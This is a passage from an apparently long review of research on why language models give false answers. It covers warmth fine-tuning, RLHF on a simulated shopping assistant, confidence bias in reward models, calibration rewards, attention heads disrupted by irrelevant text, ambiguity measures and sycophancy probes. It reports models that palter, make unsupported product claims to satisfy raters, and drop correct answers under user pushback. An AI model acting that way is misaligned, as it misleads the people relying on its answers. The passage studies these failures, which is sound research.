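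Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation test and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for differences between tests and models. In that regression, warmth training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.53, so a model that got 20% of questions wrong before the training would get about 28% wrong after it.

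The researchers also added personal remarks, false beliefs or both to the questions. In one example, the user mentions feeling down, asks whether the Earth is flat and adds, "I think the Earth is flat." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the message contained | Extra errors, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| A remark about how much depends on the answer | 7.42 |
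| A remark about the user's relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| A remark expressing admiration or deference | 5.24 |
| A remark expressing an emotion | 8.87 |
| A remark expressing sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Deference is one of the relationship remarks, and sadness is one of the emotions. Anger, happiness and closeness did not significantly change the gap. The article compares the last figure with the 6.8-point gap for messages containing neither a belief nor an emotion. That 6.8 is also the simple average over the four tests.

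When the user stated a false belief, warmth training raised the error rate by 11 points. About 7 of those points would have occurred without the false belief, which added only about 4. Sycophancy therefore accounts for less than half of the lost accuracy, even in the condition designed to provoke it.

Some of the other errors may be evasions. In a press release about the study, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) quote a warm model that was asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic and replied that some people believe they were and others have doubts. Both statements are true, but they don't answer the question, so a grader could reasonably mark the reply wrong.

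The larger gap for messages with false beliefs doesn't by itself show that warmth and false beliefs interact. False beliefs also made the original models err more, and a constant odds ratio produces a bigger rise in percentage points when the starting error rate is higher. Multiplying the odds by 1.53 adds 8 points to an error rate of 20% but 10.5 points to a rate of 40%. Sad remarks give no hint about the answer, so the result for sadness is harder to explain this way unless they also made the original models much less accurate.

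### Points and per cent

The abstract gives a rise of "+10 to +30 percentage points", but the article never shows how this range was derived. The average rise was below 10 points on every test, and the largest average in the table above is 12.1. The range may describe particular models under particular conditions, but it does not fit GPT-4o well. The losses plotted for GPT-4o, averaged over tests, are all below 10 points.

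The press release changes the unit. Rocher and colleagues write there of "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes" and of chatbots that are "up to 30% less accurate". For a model that starts with an error rate of 20%, these phrases mean different things:

| Wording | New error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 percentage points more errors | 50% |
| 30% less accurate | 44% |
| 30% more mistakes | 26% |
| The measured average for plain questions | about 28% |

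Errors rose by an average of 60.3% in relative terms, so "10 to 30 per cent more mistakes", taken literally, understates the result. The relative figure is high partly because the original models made few errors on some tests, such as the one on disinformation. For plain questions, the best single summary is the increase of 7.43 percentage points.

### What the four controls exclude

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original and warm models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The errors of the other four models are therefore unlikely to come from a general loss of ability or weaker safeguards. These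 models may have kept their knowledge but applied it less when writing a reply. Giving them the MedQA questions in multiple-choice form would test this more directly.

Answer length explains little of the increase in errors after warmth training. The warm models' answers were shorter than the originals' (734 characters on average, against 877), but each 100 characters fewer went with only 0.32 points more errors, so the difference would account for about half a point. With length in the regression, warmth training still added 6.99 points. The harm therefore differs from that of rewards for length, which can add false claims by making answers longer. Because the training itself changed the length of answers, telling both versions to write to the same length would give a cleaner comparison.

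To check whether any change of style would raise error rates as much, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were lower than the warm models' in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. This is strong evidence that neither fine-tuning itself nor the choice of conversations caused the errors. The evidence is somewhat weaker for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version (a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 0.25) to keep the training stable.

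Finally, the researchers prompted the original versions of these three models to be warm, using the instructions from the rewriting step as a system prompt. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training. The largest losses, 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B, occurred when the user stated a false belief. So warmth can reduce accuracy even without additional training.

The controls do not show which feature of the warm text causes the harm. The researchers acknowledge that warm and cold rewrites may differ in more than warmth. A cold rewrite can leave a correction blunt, while a warm one may soften it until little of it remains. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 rewrites with the originals, which is enough to find a common fault but could miss a rare one. The warm style also included validation by design, and a model that learns to validate feelings may go on to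 validate beliefs. In that case, the cause would be validation rather than friendliness.

Training on friendly rewrites that contradict the user whenever the user is wrong would separate the effects of warmth and agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues propose similar approaches, such as training on skilled therapists' replies, but leave open whether these would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

All five models date from 2024, and commercial developers may use more elaborate training. The researchers also note that messages that combine an emotional disclosure with a factual question may be rare in practice.

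### Training a model to satisfy its rater

The warmth experiment trained models to imitate warm text and used no reward, so its results don't show that raters' preferences would make a model warm or inaccurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters may implicitly reward warmth over correctness, and cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma and colleagues (2023), a study of why assistants agree with their users. OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update also mentions users' liking for agreement. The reward-model tests by Shapira and colleagues measured that tendency, but they don't show how training on raters' preferences affects a model's claims.

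Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simulated shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit*, whose title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for truth. A customer sees three products and their prices, and wants one feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant also has a table of eight features for each product and must answer questions about them. The researchers changed the entry for the desired feature in the cheapest product, so that the table showed it as present, absent or unspecified, and left everything else the same. They then compared two Llama models before and after RLHF. The table below gives the percentage of replies in which the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

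| Entry in the assistant's table | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Llama 2 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 76.5 → 94.5 |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9 → 84.5 | 22.3 → 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 18.8 → 70.9 |

The bottom row is the best measure of factual error in this experiment. The prompt contained the correct answer, so neither a vague question nor poor retrieval can explain a false claim. A claim about an unspecified feature lacks support but might be true.

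After RLHF, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase. Unverified claims rose by 55.6% and "paltering", the use of selective truths to mislead, by 57.8%. It is unclear from the text whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. The share of top ratings before training would have been about 32% if the 48% is in percentage points, and about 54% if it is relative.

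One customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly named the two models whose entries listed one. After RLHF, it recommended a third model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that its filter type was unspecified. The reply contains no false statement about the filter, so a count of false claims would miss this kind of paltering, even though it could mislead the customer into buying the wrong product.

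The changes were much smaller outside the shop. On scenarios covering 100 other kinds of assistant, unverified claims rose by 9.4% and paltering by 7.9%. On political prompts, each rose by about 4%. Most of what the models learned was therefore specific to the task they had been rewarded on.

### How reliable these measures are

A language model, o3-mini, judged each reply for unverified claims and paltering. To check its judgements, Liang and colleagues asked groups of ten people to assess 30 scenarios. o3-mini agreed with the majority in 90% of scenarios for unverified claims and 70% for paltering. The people agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.18 for unverified claims and 0.11 for paltering. In scenarios where at least 80% of the people agreed, o3-mini's judgement always matched theirs. The rise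 in unverified claims is therefore better established than the rise in paltering.

In a second check, people read o3-mini's reasons and then said whether they agreed. They agreed 89% to 96% of the time, but the reasons probably influenced them, as the researchers acknowledge.

Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models still "believed" the facts that they misreported. They asked each model separately whether a product had a feature, offered "yes" and "no" as the only options, and treated the probability of "yes" as its belief. They then calculated

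Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the claims in the replies. An index near 1 means that claims have little connection with beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, from which the researchers conclude that the models had become indifferent to the truth but not confused about it.

The index can also rise because a model needs less evidence before it makes an attractive claim, even if the model is not indifferent to its beliefs. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model claims that a feature is present whenever its belief exceeds 0.5. The correlation is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If the model lowers its threshold to 0.1, its beliefs still determine every claim, but the correlation falls to 0.52 and the index rises to 0.48.

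The shop results are compatible with this explanation. After RLHF, Llama 3 still claimed the feature more often when it was present (98%) than when it was unspecified (85%) or absent (68%). The belief question also had no option for "not specified", which was the correct answer in many scenarios. The rise in false claims about absent features doesn't depend on measuring beliefs, so these problems don't affect it.

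### Showing the rater what happened next

The "human feedback" used to train these models came from another language model, Llama 3.1 70B. In *RLHS*, the earlier work that produced the models, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had it play the customer and compare pairs of conversations. The rise in satisfaction was therefore measured by a simulated customer's ratings.

That work also includes a more informative comparison between two training methods. In ordinary training, the simulated customer rated the assistant right after the conversation. In hindsight training, the customer first found out whether the chosen product met the requirement. Both methods used the same starting model and shopping task, so the main difference was what the customer knew when rating the assistant.

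The researchers then had 200 people shop with two versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained with DPO on one kind of feedback. Participants rated the assistant twice, before and after learning whether the product had the feature they needed. Their payoff was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Result | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
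|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two assistants were almost equal, so people did not notice at the time that one was misleading them. A reward based on those ratings could not have distinguished them. This supports the view that preference training causes errors when raters can't check the claims they rate.

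It also shows that an assistant can satisfy people while making fewer false claims. Nobody trained or rated these assistants for warmth, so the result doesn't show whether an assistant can be warm and still make fewer false claims.

Both versions of Llama 3 8B also took tests unrelated to shopping. The average score on a set of hallucination tests, where higher is better, was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after hindsight training. A measure of sycophancy rose from 0.685 to 0.700 with ordinary training and fell to 0.667 with hindsight training. Ordinary training therefore did very little harm outside the shopping task, as in *Machine Bullshit*.

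### Whether reward models favour confident answers

A model can be overconfident without agreeing with the user. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that preference training produces models that fabricate in an assured tone because raters penalise admissions of uncertainty. The essay presents no experiment of its own.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested part of this claim on reward models. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They made two copies of an answer and added a confidence score out of 10 to each, with a random score from 7 to 10 on one copy and a score from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score.

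Preferring high confidence would be reasonable for a good answer, but the reward models also did so when both copies contained the worse answer. When the researchers gave the worse answer a high confidence score and the better one a low score, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than without scores.

Because the copies were otherwise identical, this is clear evidence that stated confidence affects reward. But it covers only confidence stated as a number, and most users see only words. A reward model might treat "Confidence: 9" differently from "definitely". The worse answer in a pair may also be true but poorly written, so a preference for confidence in worse answers is not the same as a preference for confident falsehoods.

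### Whether preference training worsens calibration

If rewards favour high confidence, training on them should make models express more confidence. Leng and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B before and after training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLHF. They describe calibration as worse after PPO, but their figures are mixed. Expected calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama, while for Mistral it rose by less than 2 points in most comparisons.

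Stated confidence and calibration error can move in opposite directions if accuracy changes. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence is the sum of its accuracy and calibration error. The table shows this sum, in per cent, for Llama on three tests before and after PPO. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

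| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 54.8 → 73.9 | 43.7 → 25.7 | 98.5 → 99.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.0 → 73.6 | 19.3 → 17.7 | 90.3 → 91.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7 → 41.1 | 44.4 → 47.3 | 86.1 → 88.4 |

On this calculation, Llama's confidence rose in all twelve comparisons, but by at most 2.3 points. Calibration error usually fell because accuracy rose more than confidence. On TruthfulQA, where accuracy did not improve, the extra confidence made calibration worse. Preference training therefore raised stated confidence, as expected from the bias in reward models, but the model was already so overconfident that its confidence had little room to rise further.

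### What the corrections achieve

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer in a pair and low confidence on the worse one. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average reward is 1. If r is 2, stating a confidence of 0.9 raises the reward to 2.8, and stating 0.1 lowers it to 1.2. If r is 0, a confidence of 0.9 lowers the reward to −0.8, and 0.1 raises it to 0.8. The model therefore gets the most reward by stating high confidence in answers that the reward model scores above average and low confidence in those it scores below. Neither method needs an answer key, but both depend on the reward model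 to score good answers highly.

These are the results for Llama on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning first. The last column gives the AUROC for predicting from stated confidence which answers are right (0.5 is chance).

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 20.8% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3% | 0.58 |
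| PPO with the retrained reward model | 77.1% | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| PPO with the adjusted reward | 77.0% | 4.6% | 0.58 |

Compared with ordinary PPO, the adjusted reward cut calibration error by almost three-quarters without reducing accuracy, but it did not improve AUROC. The model apparently became less confident in right and wrong answers alike, without getting better at distinguishing between them. Its confidence would give users a more accurate idea of how often it is right, but little help in deciding which answers to check.

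Developers can reward calibration directly when they have an answer key. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on small Qwen and Gemma models, using mathematics problems and other data. Models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident. Qwen2.5 3B was well calibrated after training with rewards based on the Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

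The algebra explains why. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence, c, equals the probability of being right, p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.40 for claiming certainty and 0.24 for stating 60%. A reward for correctness alone does not depend on c, so claiming certainty carries no penalty. Kalai and colleagues make the corresponding argument about benchmarks.

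The pattern was similar across models and datasets, except that Qwen 3 4B produced many badly formatted answers on one set of mathematics problems, which distorted its accuracy and calibration. The method needs questions with checkable answers, so it is easier to apply to mathematics than to a biography or medical advice.

### From numbers to words

A well-calibrated confidence score helps users only if they see it or the wording reflects it. DeVilling imagines a model that gives 70% confidence to 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. If it words every reply as "The answer is X", users have no warning about the 15 that are wrong.

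Any added hedges would also need a stable meaning. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models use the same expression with substantially different internal confidence on different datasets, often depending on how hard the questions are. For example, "probably" could go with a confidence of 60% on one subject and 85% on another (illustrative figures), so users could not learn how much weight to give it.

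*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that, in every language tested, participants relied too much on confidently worded answers. If the people who rate answers for training do the same, they may reward confident wording even in wrong answers. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because relying on an answer is different from preferring it to another.

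Researchers could test reward models on this point with a method from research on users. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly assigned a hedged, neutral or confident tone to both correct and flawed explanations. The researchers changed only marker words, such as "may" or "definitely", and checked that the edits did not affect length. Reward models could be given true and false answers edited in the same way. If "definitely" raised the reward for false answers as much as for true ones, the bias that Leng and colleagues found for numbers would extend to words.

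## Measurements inside the model

A vague question, an irrelevant passage and training that rewarded agreement may leave different traces in the computation that produces a false answer. If the question was vague, a model that has learned the facts should give a consistent answer to each reading once the prompt specifies it. If an irrelevant passage caused the error, the right answer should become less likely when researchers add the passage to the prompt and more likely again when they block its influence. If training to agree with users caused the error, the right answer may still be recoverable from the model's internal state while it writes the wrong one.

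### Logits, attention heads and activation replacement

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a model with 8 billion parameters may have about a thousand of them. Each head divides its attention among the tokens in shares that add up to 1. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one token at a time and add information associated with it.

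After the last layer, the activations at the final token determine a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A token's probability is proportional to exp(logit). If a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. If Berlin's logit then falls by 1.1 and the others stay the same, the odds fall to 3 to 1 and the probability to 75%. A fall of 2.3 instead would reduce the probability to 47%. Lowering every logit by the same amount doesn't change any of the probabilities.

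Researchers can find out which activations affect an answer by running the model on two prompts, copying some activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes.

### How an unrelated sentence weakens the right answer

Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when it contains no rival answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in five open-weight models. Their running example places different text before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is".

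| Text placed first | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowers Berlin's logit almost as much as the false statement about Munich does. The false statement is still more likely to cause an error, because it also supports Munich as the answer. The sentence about Paris helps, probably because it shows the kind of answer required.

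A drop in the right answer's logit overstates the harm if the logits of alternative answers drop too. In Llama 3.1 8B, a short irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average across the test facts, but reduced its lead over the strongest alternative by only 0.28, so the text would change few answers. A paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered the logit by 1.88 and the lead by 1.20, which cut the right answer's odds against the strongest alternative by about 70%. In Qwen2.5 7B, short irrelevant texts instead raised both the right answer's logit and its lead.

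Kukreja and colleagues then followed the computation from the question's subject to the answer. They began with what the model associates with Germany, which the irrelevant text apparently doesn't disrupt. MLPs at the token "Germany" add information related to the country, and this signal stays almost unchanged when the sentence about computers comes first. MLPs at "Computers" likewise add information related to computers.

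Next, some heads copy the irrelevant words to the final token, where the model predicts the answer. To confirm this, the researchers replaced one word's information with another's while keeping the heads' attention fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the new word. But the heads that normally pick out an answer from the text gave only about 1% of their attention to unrelated material, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer stated in the text.

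So the model still has the information about Germany, and the heads that locate answers mostly don't attend to the irrelevant sentence. To find where the harm arises, the researchers scored every head on how much it attended to the irrelevant text and how much its direct support for the right answer fell. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

These heads add support for words related to computers, but Berlin loses support mainly because they pass on less from the question. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the direct contribution of twenty heads to the right answer fell by 2.95. Only 0.04 of that drop came from the irrelevant text, and most of the rest came from weaker contributions by the subject and the words describing the relation, such as "capital".

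In some models, intrusion heads explain only part of the drop in the right answer's logit caused by a short irrelevant text. When the researchers replaced the outputs of twenty of these heads with their outputs from a run without the text, this reversed 93% of the drop in GPT-2 XL but only 24% in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Blocking the irrelevant text

A practical remedy must reduce the harm from irrelevant text without blocking useful evidence. Replacing the outputs of every attention head in the middle third of the layers recovered 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models. But it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit from a passage containing the answer.

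Kukreja and colleagues therefore chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, and left out heads that help the model find answers in passages. They blocked these heads from attending to the context when the model produced its answer. This mask removes the irrelevant material and also strengthens attention to what remains, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. If 20% of the weight had been on the blocked text, the weight on everything else rises by a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8).

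The researchers chose the heads on simple factual prompts and used the same heads for four other tasks, with four models. On one set of arithmetic problems, an irrelevant sentence lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and the mask raised it to 51%, recovering 13 of the 28 lost points.

| Task | Lost accuracy recovered by masking about ten heads | Recovered by replacing the final token's activations |
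|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with added quantities (GSM-DC) | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| Arithmetic with an irrelevant sentence (GSM-IC) | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| Medical research questions (PubMedQA) | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | 57% | 97.6% |

In the appendix, which compares the methods on the same set of conditions, the mask's PubMedQA result is lower, at 45%. Masking twenty heads, some of which also attend to useful evidence, recovered only about 30% on average.

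The last column shows the results of a different intervention, in which the researchers replaced the final token's activations at each step of the answer with those from a run without the irrelevant text. This requires a clean prompt, whose answer could be used directly. The 97.6% result is also less surprising than it looks, because in three of the four models the replacement took place at layer 30 of 32, leaving little computation that could still go wrong. It confirms that the irrelevant text has corrupted the final token's activations by that point, but doesn't show where the corruption began.

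The mask doesn't require a clean run, but someone must specify which part of the prompt to block. Search tools often return irrelevant text along with the answer. When a prompt contained both, blocking all the added text in a set of twenty attention heads lowered the correct answer's probability in three of the five models.

The detailed analysis covers base models released between 2019 and 2024, with no more than about 8 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions or decline questions. The results are good evidence that irrelevant text can weaken a known answer in such models, but a large assistant may respond to such text differently. The mechanism may also differ when a distracting passage suggests a plausible wrong answer, because that answer can compete directly with the right one.

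### Separating a vague question from missing knowledge

When a model gives different answers to the same question, the question may be ambiguous, or the model may not know the answer. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates these cases by having a model write clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", each clarification names a different country, such as the United States. The model then answers each clarified question several times.

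They measure the spread of answers with entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each distinct answer. Entropy is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 bit when two answers are equally common. The split is

entropy of all answers pooled = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy within each clarification

Disagreement between a model's answers to different clarifications of a question suggests that the question is vague, while disagreement between its answers to the same clarification suggests that the model lacks knowledge. These estimate what statisticians call aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively, although Hou and colleagues note that their measure of epistemic uncertainty departs from the usual definition.

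Suppose a user asks "When was this president born?" and the clarifications name Washington and Lincoln with equal weight. The table shows four ways a model might respond.

| Answers for Washington | Answers for Lincoln | Pooled entropy | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1732 | Always 1809 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1732 (90%), 1731 (10%) | 1809 (90%), 1811 (10%) | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
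| 1811 (50%), 1815 (50%) | 1811 (50%), 1815 (50%) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Always 1811 | Always 1811 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the pooled answers have shares of 45%, 5%, 45% and 5%, which gives an entropy of 1.47 bits. The answers to each clarification have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 1.00 bit comes from the two readings. A system could respond by asking which president the user meant.

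The third row has the same pooled entropy as the first but a different cause. The model guesses between the same two years for both presidents, so it needs better information, and asking the user for a name would not help. The split reflects the model's ignorance but not the vagueness of the question, because both readings produce the same guesses. In the fourth row, the model repeats one wrong year. Both parts of the split are zero, as they would be if the model knew the right answer.

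Hou and colleagues tested whether disagreement between clarifications could identify ambiguous questions. GPT-3.5 answered 200 questions from AmbigQA, a benchmark that labels questions as ambiguous or clear, and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. Disagreement identified the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The entropy of GPT-3.5's answers to the original questions had an AUROC of 0.55. Using the benchmark's own clarifications raised the AUROC for disagreement to 0.90, so writing good clarifications was much of the difficulty.

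### Later tests of the split

In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) tested this method on newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method again scored 0.72 on AmbigQA, but only 0.58 on questions about images and 0.56 on requests for database queries.

They argue that a model's answers can distort the measure of vagueness in two ways. The model's ignorance can hide vagueness, as in the table's third row. A model can also give different answers to two wordings of the same reading, which makes a clear question look vague. They tested for such effects by keeping the clarifications fixed and changing only the model that answered. Measured vagueness should not depend on that model, but on AmbigQA the AUROC was up to 4.2 points lower for a smaller model than for a larger one from the same family.

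The two parts of the split also correlated across questions, at up to about 0.5 for a related method. Nahum and colleagues treat this as leakage because they assume the two kinds of uncertainty should be independent. That assumption is too strong for real questions. Questions about obscure subjects may be vaguely worded, as in the example of the minor official, so some of the correlation could be genuine.

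Their alternative groups the clarifications by meaning and calculates the entropy of the different readings, without asking the model for answers. This raised the average AUROC across the three tests from 0.61 to 0.63 and used far less computation, but it still missed much of the ambiguity. It also can't show whether the model knows any of the answers.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, treat dependence on the model as useful information. Someone who asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* could mean the 1967 film (Sterling Holloway) or the 2016 one (Scarlett Johansson). The question is ambiguous regardless of the model, but a model with information about only the 2016 film can give only one of these answers.

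One method estimates which answers a model has available by prompting it to list possible answers, write a clarified question for each, and answer those questions. The method keeps an answer only if the model returns to it reliably. It recovered the available answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Most earlier methods were near chance at detecting whether a model had more than one answer available.

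Their rule is that a model should decline if it has no answer, give the answer if it has one, and ask for clarification if it has several. This rule still allows factual errors. A model that knows only the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson" to a user who meant the 1967 one, and that would be the right response under the rule.

Some researchers doubt that two kinds of uncertainty are enough. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes vague input, missing knowledge, and the randomness with which a model picks its words. Otherwise, random variation in sampled answers could look like missing knowledge.

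### Models trained on artificially vague words

Comparing a model's answers doesn't show how it represents a vague word. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or children's stories in which they had replaced pairs of words with a single made-up word. "Structalade" replaced the unrelated words "structure" and "marmelade", so it had two distinct meanings. "Papango" replaced "mango" and "papaya", so it worked like a general term that doesn't specify which fruit is meant.

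When the new words replaced every occurrence of the old ones, the models predicted text more accurately overall. Part of this gain is almost automatic, since a model no longer has to choose between mango and papaya. The gain disappeared when the new words replaced only half the occurrences. Passages containing words with two meanings were also harder to predict than other passages.

The researchers then gave the models sentences such as "This is another structalade, like the other marmelade" and compared the activations with those for a sentence about marmelade alone. In the middle layers, the activations moved towards the meaning the sentence indicated. For general terms such as "papango", they did not move. When the sentence gave no clue, the activations for words with two meanings were closer to the more frequent original word. If larger models do the same with names, this could help explain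 why a model answers the best-known reading of a vague question without mentioning the others.

The difference between the two kinds of word may have a simpler explanation. Mango and papaya already have similar representations, so a shift from "papango" towards either may be too small to detect. The study measured how well models predict the next token, and its models were far too small to test for factual errors. Its results are a reason to study double meanings separately from missing detail, but they don't show which causes more false answers.

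### Ignorance or misreporting

When a model confirms a user's wrong date, it may not have stored the right one, or it may have stored it and failed to report it. Better sources would help if the right date is missing, but a failure to report it calls for a change in what training rewards.

Researchers can first ask a model a question without including a user's opinion. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a test set built this way from a model's answers to multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. The researchers then add a user who prefers a different option and collect replies in which the model agrees with that user. These replies contradict the model's earlier answer, which may itself be false.

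*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a longer conversation in which the model corrects the claim that swimming right after eating causes dangerous stomach cramps. It maintains the correction through three rounds of pushback, then endorses the claim on the fifth turn. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the reversal, since the correction is still in the conversation.

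But the model might have treated the user's insistence as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a way to distinguish this from merely going along with the user. The researchers keep only questions that a model answers correctly by itself, then add support for a wrong option. They vary whether the support comes from the user or an outside source, and whether the user will see the reply. A model that is merely going along with the user should behave differently when the user can't see its reply. If the source of the claim makes no difference, sycophancy may arise in much the same way as errors caused by a retrieved passage with a false answer.

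Researchers can also look for the correct answer in earlier layers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into token predictions as if that layer were the last. If the correct answer, "Berlin", ranks first in the middle layers and "Munich" replaces it only near the end, the model probably had the correct answer available and then shifted away from it.

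*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises results from seven models with about 7 billion parameters. A user's simple statement of opinion reliably made the models sycophantic, while a claim of expertise had almost no effect. The models' preferred output shifted in the late layers, and deeper changes in the activations followed. The late shift is more consistent with the models misreporting information they hold than with their lacking it. But the researchers did not compare the models before and after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that preference training caused the shift. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports finding no earlier work that systematically measured when sycophancy emerges during a real training process.

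### The limits of probes

A probe, such as the classifier in Huq and colleagues' experiment, is a simple statistical model that predicts something about a language model from its activations. Probes could in principle detect that a language model represents the true answer even when it gives a false one, but a probe can also score highly for other reasons.

In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes predict how strongly a model leans towards a user's wrong answer at the end of each sentence of its reasoning. The target is

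log [P(correct answer) ÷ P(user's wrong answer)]

If these probabilities are 60% and 20%, the value is log 3, or about 1.1; if they are swapped, it is about −1.1. The probe explained 74% of the variation in this measure for an 8-billion-parameter model and 48% for a smaller one, so the activations contain information about the coming answer. Some success is expected, however, because the model calculates its probabilities from its activations. A model that had never learned the right answer could be just as predictable. This result alone therefore doesn't establish the paper's suggestion that the probe detects active suppression of the correct answer.

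A probe can also learn a shortcut. If the user is wrong in every training example, the probe can score perfectly by detecting whether the reply matches the user's opinion, without any information about truth. This shortcut is less useful if the data also include cases in which the user is right, as the test set in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* does. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) acknowledges a related problem. It compares activations for prompts that contain an agreeing or a disagreeing answer, so any difference between them may partly reflect which answer the prompt contained.

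Finally, a model may hold information that it doesn't use. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) therefore adds a test called steering, in which the researchers shift the activations in the direction the probe found and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A change would show that the direction can affect answers, but not that preference training created it.

To attribute a probe's result to training, researchers would have to test matched copies of a model, such as the original and warm versions in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the original answers 80% of questions correctly and the warm copy 70%, while separate probes recover the right answer for 80% of questions in both. The warm copy would seem to still contain the information but give fewer correct answers. If its probe score also fell to 70%, loss of information would be more plausible, although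 training might only have stored the same facts in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

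## Experiments that vary several causes together

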